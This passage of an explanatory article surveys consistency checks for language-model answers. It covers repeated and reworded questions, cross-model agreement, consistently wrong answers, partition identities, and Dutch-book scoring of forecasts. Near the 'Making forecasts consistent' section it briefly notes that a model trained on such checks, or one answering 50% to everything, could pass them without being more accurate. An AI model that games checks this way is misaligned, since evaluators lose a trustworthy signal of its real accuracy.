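| Senators (wrong answers caught) | 29.6% | 97.0% | 45.6% | 85.6% |
| HotpotQA (AUROC) | 74.2% | 81.3% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Natural Questions (AUROC) | 70.5% | 77.2% | 72.7% | 77.2% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Rewording the question beat repeating it on all four datasets. Using a second model helped on HotpotQA, gave no improvement over rewording alone on Natural Questions, and made detection worse on the senator questions, many of which the second model refused to answer.

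The first two rows probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves, and the correct answer was always "yes" for the primes and always "no" for the senators. A model that called every number prime would have caught every wrong answer in the first dataset without doing any arithmetic. Those rows also contain no correct answers, so they can't show false alarms. In a version where half the answers were correct, rewording raised AUROC from 65.9% to 99.4% on the primes and from 56.1% to 99.7% on the senators, but a model with the same habit would do well there too. The other two datasets are a better guide, and rewording gained about seven points on them.

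Changing the prompt helps less when the aim is to choose an answer. Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of vote using LaMDA-137B, an older Google model. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 17.1% without voting, 27.7% with a vote over 40 sampled replies to one prompt, and only 19.2% with a vote over 40 prompts that gave the worked examples in different orders. The two results are compatible because the prompts changed the order of the examples but not the question, and sampling produced more varied reasoning to vote on.

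Later studies have mostly examined adding a second model rather than rewording the question. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the pattern of agreement among repeated answers to estimate the best detection score possible from those answers alone. They found that existing methods were already close to it. Adding a second model's answers raised the best possible score, in some cases even when the second model was weaker than the first.

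To save money, Xue and colleagues also proposed calling the second model only when agreement among the first model's replies was moderate. When agreement is high, their procedure accepts the answer, so it would miss the 3691 error if the first model repeated it every time.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, reduced the computation in another way. They feed the question and the first model's answer to a second model, which generates no text, and measure how improbable the answer's words are under that model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. They note that having the second model write its own answer detects errors better but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation. All their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and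 their baseline did not use repeated answers, so this is only a partial follow-up to SAC3.

A second model is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. In the set-membership test, Hergert and colleagues found that the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models tended to fail on the same prompts, while most other pairs overlapped much less, which is a reason to choose a second model from another family. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that in one such pair, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in the same way.

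Ding found more overlap on harder questions. Of 15 GPQA questions that both gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10, where chance would give about 5. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options.

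## Why a consistently wrong model passes

A model can get both counts for L wrong and still pass the odd and even check every time. Suppose it labels each of the eight numbers as odd or even, then counts the labels. Each number has exactly one label and is counted once, so the two counts sum to eight whether or not the labels are right.

The same argument works for any partition identity. Let an assignment f be a rule that puts each of n items into exactly one of k classes, and let Cⱼ(f) be the number of items it puts into class j. Then

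C₁(f) + C₂(f) + … + Cₖ(f) = n

for every f. The proof of the identity never uses the correct classes. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the numbers in L as odd or even, and only one is right, but all 256 give counts that sum to 8. Marking against the answer key would catch 200 of them. The other 56 give the correct counts of 5 and 3, in 55 cases because they mislabel as many odd numbers as even ones.

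The check can only detect a model's failure to give each number exactly one label, odd or even, across the two conversations. This happens when the model skips a number, counts one twice, or labels the same number differently in each conversation. Some repeated mistakes are therefore caught, such as overlooking 41 in both conversations, which makes the sum too low. But if the model calls 41 even in both, the sum is still correct and the model passes.

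Other identities have the same weakness. If a model adds up L as 88 instead of 89 and divides by 8, it gets a mean of 11, which passes the check because 8 × 11 = 88. If it mistakes 33 for the largest number and calculates the range from it, it gets 51, which also passes because 33 − (−18) = 51. An identity is harder to satisfy by accident if it ties the labels to something the model computes separately. For example, the sum of L is odd, so the number of odd entries must be odd, and only 128 of the 256 possible labelings meet that condition.

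### One fault in two programs

The way the second count is made matters, as a common programming mistake shows. In C and Java, dividing −7 by 2 leaves a remainder of −1, so a program that tests for a remainder of 1 misses −7 and −3 and finds only three odd numbers in L (33, 5 and 41).

If the program instead counts every number that fails the odd test as even, it gets five even numbers and passes the check, because 3 + 5 = 8. But both of its counts are wrong, so it is worse than a program that tests for even numbers separately, which gets the even count right.

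The mistake is common enough that CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, has a rule for it, *Bad check for oddness*, which warns that the test treats all negative numbers as even. *Expressive Puzzlers*, a chapter of *Java Puzzlers* on surprising behaviour in Java, uses it as its first puzzle. The function gives the wrong answer for a quarter of all inputs, because half are negative and half of those are odd.

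A list of eight numbers drawn at random from −1000 to 1000 has a 90% chance of containing at least one negative odd number. If the program tested for odd and even separately, its two counts would not add up to the list length on 90% of such lists. If it counted every number that failed the odd test as even, it would get both counts wrong on the same 90% of lists, but they would always add up to the list length.

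An even count is a useful check on an odd count only if the two could fail to sum to the list length. Testing whether each number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2 examines the list again by a different rule, whereas counting every number not classed as odd as even is the same as subtracting the odd count from the list length. If a language model applies the same faulty rule in two separate conversations, its even count adds no more information than that subtraction would.

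### Other routes to a consistent error

A model can reach wrong answers that agree in many other ways. The table gives some constructed examples for L.

| What the model does | Odd count | Even count |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the labels "odd" and "even" | 3 | 5 |
| Misreads the question and counts numbers in odd and even positions | 4 | 4 |
| Believes that every negative number is even | 3 | 5 |
| Goes by a number's first digit instead of its last | 6 | 2 |
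| Miscounts the odd numbers as 4 and subtracts from 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Answers half the length of the list | 4 | 4 |

All six pairs sum to 8. Because three of these habits and the mislabelling of 41 all give counts of 4 and 4, a reader can't identify the cause from the pair alone.

A model could answer both the odd-count and even-count questions with half the list length, without counting. All of LLMThinkBench's list lengths are even, so the two answers would always sum to the length, and the model's violation rate would be zero. If each number is equally likely to be odd or even, the answers would be right on about 27% of the eight-number lists and 10% of the 64-number lists.

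### How consistent models are when they are wrong

Researchers have found a real case similar to the half-length habit. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021) tested nine language models, older and smaller than today's chatbots, that they or others had trained to compare pairs of sentences. They changed the input without changing its meaning, either by swapping the two labelled sentences or by replacing the colon after each label with brackets. They measured consistency as the share of judgments that stayed the same.

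The MRPC task is to decide whether two sentences are equivalent. Electra-small was 100% consistent under both changes because it called every pair equivalent. Its accuracy was therefore the share of pairs that were equivalent, 68.4%, which was the lowest of the nine models. Electra-large was right on 87.7% of pairs but gave the same answer on only 92.6% when the sentences were swapped. On this task, ranking the models by consistency would have put the least accurate one first.

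A model that varies its answers from question to question but sticks to wrong ones is harder to spot than a model that gives one answer to everything. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024), in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, looked for such models by scoring consistency separately for right and wrong answers. They gave 26 models 3,000 factual questions that the training data probably covered, and 3,000 about future events or invented people, where the only good answer was to admit not knowing.

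After each answer, the researchers asked the model the same question 20 more times in multiple-choice form. The options were the model's original answer, three similar alternatives and "unsure". The consistency score was the share of those 20 times that the model chose its original answer. Ideally, this score would be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

The two scores tended to rise together. Across the 26 models, their correlation was 0.81 when the prompt contained no worked examples and between 0.51 and 0.78 when it did. Without examples, Llama 3 Instruct 70B stuck with its correct answers 94% of the time and with its wrong answers on the factual questions 78% of the time. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 50% and 27%. When Llama 3 had made up a fact about an invented person or a future event, it still chose its original answer 59% of the time.

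The scores for wrong answers may be somewhat too high. The three alternatives were plausible substitutes for the model's own answer but did not necessarily include the correct one, so a model that would have switched to the correct answer might not have had that option.

*Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by repeating each multiple-choice question ten times, with the right answer always among the options. An answer counted as consistent if at least nine of the ten replies matched. The table shows some of the results on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, at a low temperature of 0.3.

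| Model | Overall accuracy | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy on those questions | Consistent but wrong, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.0% | 53% | 81% | 10% |
| deepseek-llm-7b | 48.5% | 74% | 55% | 33% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.0% | 99% | 71% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 98% | 81% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% | 96% | 84% | 15% |

Consistency is a useful sign of accuracy for Llama-3-8B, whose consistent answers are right 81% of the time, compared with 59% for its answers overall. It adds almost nothing for Llama-3.3-70B, which answers 98% of questions consistently, so its consistent answers are barely more accurate than its answers overall. Mixtral is more consistent than Qwen but nearly 13 points less accurate.

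### Whether consistent errors disappear as models improve

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the reduction seems to be mainly in inconsistent ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* tested this on nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. For each wrong answer, the researchers drew 15 more replies with some randomness. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so.

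Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern. Between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 Instruct, the share of factual questions answered wrongly fell from 53.9% to 36.8%, but consistency on the wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 78.1%. Multiplying the two gives the rate of consistently wrong answers, which hardly changed (28.6% and 28.8%). This rate was also nearly flat across the three sizes of Llama 2 chat, at 20.7%, 21.1% and 21.7%. One exception was the base version of Llama 3, which had no training to follow instructions. Its rate fell from 32.2% to 21.4%.

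These errors are hard to find by repeating the question. One widely used detector, semantic entropy, groups replies by meaning and flags a wide spread as a sign of error. For Llama3.1-8B on the science questions, *Too Consistent to Detect* reports an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for self-consistent ones. This is partly because self-consistent errors, by definition, have no spread in meaning. Some right answers do, so the detector can rate them as more suspicious than the errors.

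Detectors that don't compare replies also did worse on self-consistent errors. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.76 for inconsistent errors and 0.63 for self-consistent ones. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Self-consistent errors seem to resemble correct answers in the model's activations as well as in its replies.

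Many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) examined whether this makes errors more alike. Althoubi collected eight answers per problem on five benchmarks from two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can run with reasoning on or off using the same parameters. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one would not settle the question, since they usually differ in training too.

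The study measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If there are n wrong answers, and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this chance is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where the sum runs over all the different wrong answers. Suppose a model miscounts the odd numbers in L six times and answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 6. The four 4s contribute 4 × 3 = 12 and the others nothing, so C = 12/30 = 0.4.

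C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they got different problems wrong in the two modes, which alone could have changed C. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that produced at least two wrong answers in each mode. C was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, so the main evidence is that C was higher with reasoning every time.

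Reasoning still helped overall, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. But asking again was less likely to produce a different wrong answer.

None of these studies includes the strongest models of 2026 or tests odd and even counts. If the pattern also holds for those models and counts, a falling violation rate will overstate how much a model has improved.

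### Errors that different models share

Asking one model for the odd count and another for the even count doesn't expose an error that both models make. If both treat negative numbers as even, then for a list of eight numbers, one might answer 3 and the other 5, which still add up to 8.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models on the 71-model leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

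Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them.

Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. If one wrong option is much more tempting than the others, two unrelated models may both choose it. That would explain the agreement but wouldn't make it better evidence that the answer is right.

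In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Llama3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% figure because the two percentages are of different totals. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong, and a second model gets 20 of those wrong too, 12 of them with the same wrong answer. The overlap is 12% of the first model's errors but 60% of the questions that both got wrong. The studies also used different kinds of question, and *Too Consistent to Detect* required the second model to repeat the error consistently.

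The first percentage shows what share of a model's errors a comparison with the other model would miss, and the second shows how little agreement means when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both. It takes five answers from each model to a GPQA Diamond question and counts how many of the 25 cross-model pairs have the same wrong answer. The measure rises when two models fail on the same questions and when they choose the same wrong option.

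Adding more models may not remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But an examiner without an answer key would not know which model was best, so the vote might still be the better choice. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, which is weak evidence that the models collectively knew the answers, because 15 random guessers would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions.

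Shared errors are a particular problem when an examiner uses one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Kim and colleagues found that this overstates the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because the judge accepts wrong answers that match its own. The overstatement was often largest for models from the judge's own company.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong instead. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found six that all four got wrong. On one of them, every model chose D while the key gave B. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key, so a shared "error" is not always the models' mistake. Anyone can check the key for L by counting.

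### When consistency is good evidence

Consistent answers are usually more likely to be right than inconsistent ones. When the prompt contained no worked examples, all 26 models that Zheng and colleagues tested stuck to their right answers on the factual questions more often than to their wrong ones. On MMLU-Redux, Pinhanez and colleagues found that the consistent answers were at least slightly more accurate than the model's average at every temperature.

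A passed check is weaker evidence that both counts are right when the same error affects both. Suppose a model gets both counts right on 80 of 100 lists, and the check catches 90% of the wrong pairs caused by unrelated slips. If all 20 wrong pairs come from such slips, two pass, and 80 of the 82 passing pairs (98%) are right. If 10 of the wrong pairs instead come from misclassifying numbers as odd or even in the same way for both counts, those 10 pass along with one of the others, and 80 of the 91 passing pairs (88%) are right. If all 20 come from that shared error, every pair passes and 80% are right, the same as without the check.

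Agreement is also better evidence when many different wrong answers are possible. GPQA offers only three wrong options per question, while answers on AIME, the mathematics competition, can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Ding found a stronger correlation between agreement and correctness on AIME in all six pairs of results. For gpt-4.1-mini with a plain prompt, the correlation was 0.52 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.26 to 0.35 on GPQA. The two tests differ in other ways, so the number of possible answers may not be the only reason. The count of odd numbers in L has nine possible values, but most wrong counts will probably be within one or two of the right one, so there are fewer likely wrong answers than the range suggests.

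Answers that stay the same despite more randomness are more likely to be right, at least for a small model. When Pinhanez and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of questions that Llama-3-8B answered consistently fell from 53% to 11%, but the accuracy of those consistent answers rose from 81% to 94%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the accuracy of consistent answers rose only from 81% to 83%.

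Majority voting can reduce accuracy on hard questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 replies per question from Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA Diamond. A majority vote was less accurate than a single reply on 56.6% of the questions, and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. This happens when the most common answer is wrong. On questions this hard, strong agreement can mean only that the model often repeats the same mistake.

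Writing out the reasoning may help, but many errors remain. In Ding's GPQA results, 39% of gpt-4.1-mini's answers with high self-agreement were wrong with a plain prompt, compared with 28% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Comparing different models by consistency alone is riskier than comparing answers from one model that way, as the Mixtral and Qwen results show. The same risk applies to comparing successive versions of a model. Suppose an early version gives odd and even counts that don't sum to the list length on 20% of lists, and wrong counts that do on another 5%. A later version cuts the first figure to 2%, but the second stays at 5%. Inconsistent answers have fallen by 90%, but the share of lists with a wrong count has fallen by only 72%, from 25% to 7%, and the check now misses five of every seven lists with an error.

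## Checks on answers that have no answer key

Many questions, unlike the odd and even counts of L, have no answer key. Nobody can grade a forecast about 2035 until then, and no human player can reliably correct a chess program that beats every human. In law the answer may never be known, because a court that jails a suspect can't learn whether he would have committed another crime on bail. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) takes its tests from these three areas, and later studies of forecasts build on it.

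### Probabilities that must sum to one

Dividing the odd and even counts by the length of the list gives probabilities that must sum to 1. A number drawn at random from the eight in L is odd with probability 5/8 and even with probability 3/8.

The same is true of any event and its negation, the event's not happening. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) derives this from two axioms. The probability that some possible outcome occurs is 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. An event and its negation can't both happen, and one of them must. The argument extends to any complete set of exclusive outcomes E₁ to Eₖ:

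P(E₁) + P(E₂) + … + P(Eₖ) = 1

As with counts, the outcomes must not overlap or leave a gap. Fluri and colleagues pair "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" with a question about "less than or equal to half". If the second question were about "less than half", neither would cover an even split.

Suppose a model gives a 0.7 chance that a bill will pass this year and, in a separate conversation, a 0.4 chance that it won't. These forecasts sum to 1.1, but they should sum to 1. If the true probability of passing is p, the two errors are |0.7 − p| and |0.4 − (1 − p)|, which add up to at least 0.1 for any p. At least one forecast is therefore off by 0.05 or more.

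If the model had answered 0.9 and 0.1, it would have passed, even if the bill had almost no chance.

The outcome of one vote wouldn't show whether 0.9 was a good forecast either, because events with a true probability of 0.9 don't happen one time in ten. Researchers therefore average over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

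### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared the program's ratings across the rotations and reflections of each. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%.

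Another check compared Leela's rating of a position before and after the move it recommended. In one position from a master-level game, Leela rated Black's chance of winning at 68% before the move and at zero after it, so at least one of those ratings must have been badly wrong.

These rates depend on how the examiner looks for failures. When the researchers deliberately looked for positions that would confuse Leela, they found up to nine times as many large discrepancies as in random positions. Letting Leela search eight times as much before rating a position reduced the failures to between a third and about a seventh of the earlier number.

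For forecasts, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 a benchmark of 380 questions, with 1,220 variants in all. It included 175 pairs of a question and its negation. If f(q₁) and f(q₂) are the model's probabilities for the two, the size of the violation is

|f(q₁) + f(q₂) − 1|

The forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 have a violation score of 0.1. The researchers called a violation strong if its score exceeded 0.2, and they used similar 0-to-1 scales for three other checks.

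| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Reworded questions get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation explains only a small part of this. Sending the same question four times without rewording it produced less than 20% as many strong violations.

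They also tried prompting the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together. GPT-4's rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on the rewording check and from 58.8% to 68.6% on the Bayes' rule check. As with the two counts, answers given in one reply aren't independent, so the lower negation figure is weak evidence about the model's forecasts.

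The bail test used the records of 1,560 real suspects. Fluri and colleagues changed each record in ten ways, for example by adding earlier crimes, and asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The researchers suggest the rate was low because the records contained few facts, which made it easy to apply a simple rule consistently, though that rule could still be legally wrong.

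In another legal test, a small language model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording one randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

Fluri and colleagues mostly used relations that always hold, so that every failure would reveal a real mistake, and accepted that they would miss other mistakes. They acknowledge that finding no failures does not show that a model is correct.

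### Generating and scoring related forecasts

Writing question pairs by hand is slow, so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) automated it in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They collected 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, using 1,000 of these to compare consistency with accuracy. All of them had known outcomes from after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as the negation of one question or the conjunction of two ("Will both A and B happen?").

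Many combinations of questions would be absurd, such as asking about a company's value given a country's rice harvest. So the researchers had a model rate how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the 200 highest-rated of 2,000 combinations for each check. A model also rejected sets in which, for example, the supposed negation wasn't a true negation. Finally, they asked the forecasting model each question separately.

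The table shows four of the benchmark's ten checks, with the violation rates of o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on the questions from the forecasting sites and from the news.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Forecasts that break it | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and not-A sum to 1 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same probability | 0.5 and 0.7 | 56% | 53% |
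| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | "A and B" is no more likely than A or B alone, and at least A + B − 1 | 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.2 for both | 24% | 23% |

The last two rates are probably lower because those checks set only limits. If a model gives 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, any answer from 0.3 to 0.6 for A and B both being true will pass. The negation and paraphrase checks require a specific value, within a small tolerance.

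The checks need a tolerance because a model that answers 48% one day and 50% the next isn't seriously inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues score each violation by how much money a bettor could make from it. If a forecaster gives a bill a 0.7 chance of passing and a 0.4 chance of failing, and treats those numbers as prices, the bettor can charge the forecaster 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bill passes and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it fails. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 either way.

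In the researchers' version, prices change as the bettor trades. For probabilities a and b of an event and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give √0.81 + √0.01 = 1, whose logarithm is 0, so there is no profit. Answers of 0.7 and 0.4 score about 0.011. The researchers count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, so 0.7 and 0.4 just fail. That threshold corresponds roughly to answers of 0.5 and 0.6. Answers of 0.5 and 0.51 score only 0.0001 and pass.

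The formula penalizes discrepancies more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.057. The larger penalty makes sense because 0.89 implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, eleven times the stated 1%.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Paleka and colleagues compared consistency violations with Brier scores for forecasters built on eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Higher scores are worse on both measures, so a positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. They left out forecasters that did worse than answering 0.5 every time.

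When the betting score was averaged over all ten checks, the correlation was 0.62 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions, but individual checks differed widely. The best check, which tested whether the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A equals the probability of both, had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set but −0.36 on the second, where forecasters whose probabilities for a statement and its negation came closest to summing to 1 tended to be less accurate.

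Some of the overall correlation probably reflects general ability, since more capable models tend to be more consistent and to forecast better. Error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test without forecasting questions, correlated with the Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The number of forecasters was also small.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) later found a stronger relationship in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall into various ranges. A Dutch book is economists' term for a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Instead of checking chosen pairs of answers, they calculated the largest guaranteed profit from all 14 answers about a stock together. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 for the two combined, although the parts sum to only 0.7833. Betting a third of a unit on each of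 the three answers guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

The models' rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. But average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216. A model can therefore be far more consistent than another but only slightly more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar also point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent.

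### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasters are usually less accurate, an obvious idea is to make their forecasts consistent. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks the model related questions and replaces its answers with the consistent ones that would earn the bettor the most. For example, it turns 0.7 and 0.4 into about 0.65 and 0.35.

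The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but neither their accuracy nor their consistency on other checks reliably improved. The researchers warn that training a model on such checks could have the same result. A forecaster with no knowledge of the subject can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question.

In the example, the correction improves accuracy only slightly. Changing the forecast that the bill will pass from 0.7 to 0.65, and the forecast that it will fail from 0.4 to 0.35, lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005 either way. The sum drops from 0.25 to 0.245 if the bill passes and from 0.85 to 0.845 if it fails. But if the bill passes, the forecast that it will pass is less accurate after the correction, because 0.65 is further from 1 than 0.7 is.

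Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by using the reasons behind the forecasts. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, answered each question and several related ones. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to produce new forecasts. They tested the method on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026. The table shows the change in Brier score from GPT-5.1's original forecasts; lower scores are better.

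| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Moving forecasts to the nearest consistent values | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helps because, unlike the probabilities alone, it shows which forecast has better evidence behind it.

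Training a model for accuracy can improve its results on some consistency checks and worsen them on others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compares a small model before and after training on forecasting questions, using Paleka and colleagues' checks. The average betting score, which is lower when answers are more consistent, fell by 75% for conjunction and 67% for consequence but rose by 46% for negation.

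### How current models do

Whether current models pass the simplest checks depends on how they are questioned. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models handled mutually exclusive and nested questions correctly. For one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports an average negation gap of 0.122 when the model stated a probability in words and 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the likelihood of the model's first word. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold.

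In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models and found that they nearly always passed the simple sum checks. For a typical set of outcomes, each model's probabilities summed to within 0.02 of 1. Some models did much worse on a harder identity, the law of total probability.

One of Potash's problems asks whether a textile plant will close. A newspaper has reported on the plant, and the prompt gives information about how reliable news sources are. Given the evidence, the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258 and careless with probability 0.742. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must then be

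0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked each model for all five probabilities in separate conversations and compared its direct answer with the one calculated from its other four. On average, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest gap, equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%.

Asking some questions in three wordings helped separate noise from lasting inconsistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's gaps tended to persist across all three wordings.

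Potash could compute exact answers to all of these problems, which showed how well the check found errors. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The direct answers were on average two to five times further from the truth when the gap was large than when it was close to zero.

Part of this follows from arithmetic, because the gap can't exceed the sum of the errors in the two answers it compares. A large gap therefore proves that at least one answer has a large error, but the gap can be small when both answers are wrong by the same amount. Even where the gap was close to zero, the direct answers were off by the equivalent of 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error may come from how models turned words such as "usually" into numbers.

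The gap between a model's direct and calculated answers doesn't show which one to trust. When the gap was large, Gemini's calculated answer was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, but Haiku's was closer only 28% of the time.

### When the answers are in words

A program can add two probabilities, but it can't easily tell whether two paragraphs contradict each other. Researchers often use a language model to judge this, but the model can make mistakes too.

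The simplest approach is to compare the statements in pairs, which can miss a contradiction. Take these statements about L:

- The list has 8 numbers.
- Exactly 5 of its numbers are odd.
- Exactly 4 of its numbers are even.

A model's answers for the length of a list, its number of odd entries and its number of even entries can be inconsistent even when any two of them could be true together. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, give a similar example with three statements: a train arrives at either 8 or 9, it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9.

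Song and colleagues built two datasets of consistent and inconsistent sets of statements and asked GPT-4o to classify them. They scored it by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on each kind of set and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.926 and 0.710 on the two datasets when it saw each set whole, but only 0.566 and 0.493 when it compared the statements in pairs. Pairwise comparison also raises false alarms, because wrongly judging one pair inconsistent makes the whole set count as inconsistent, and larger sets have more pairs.

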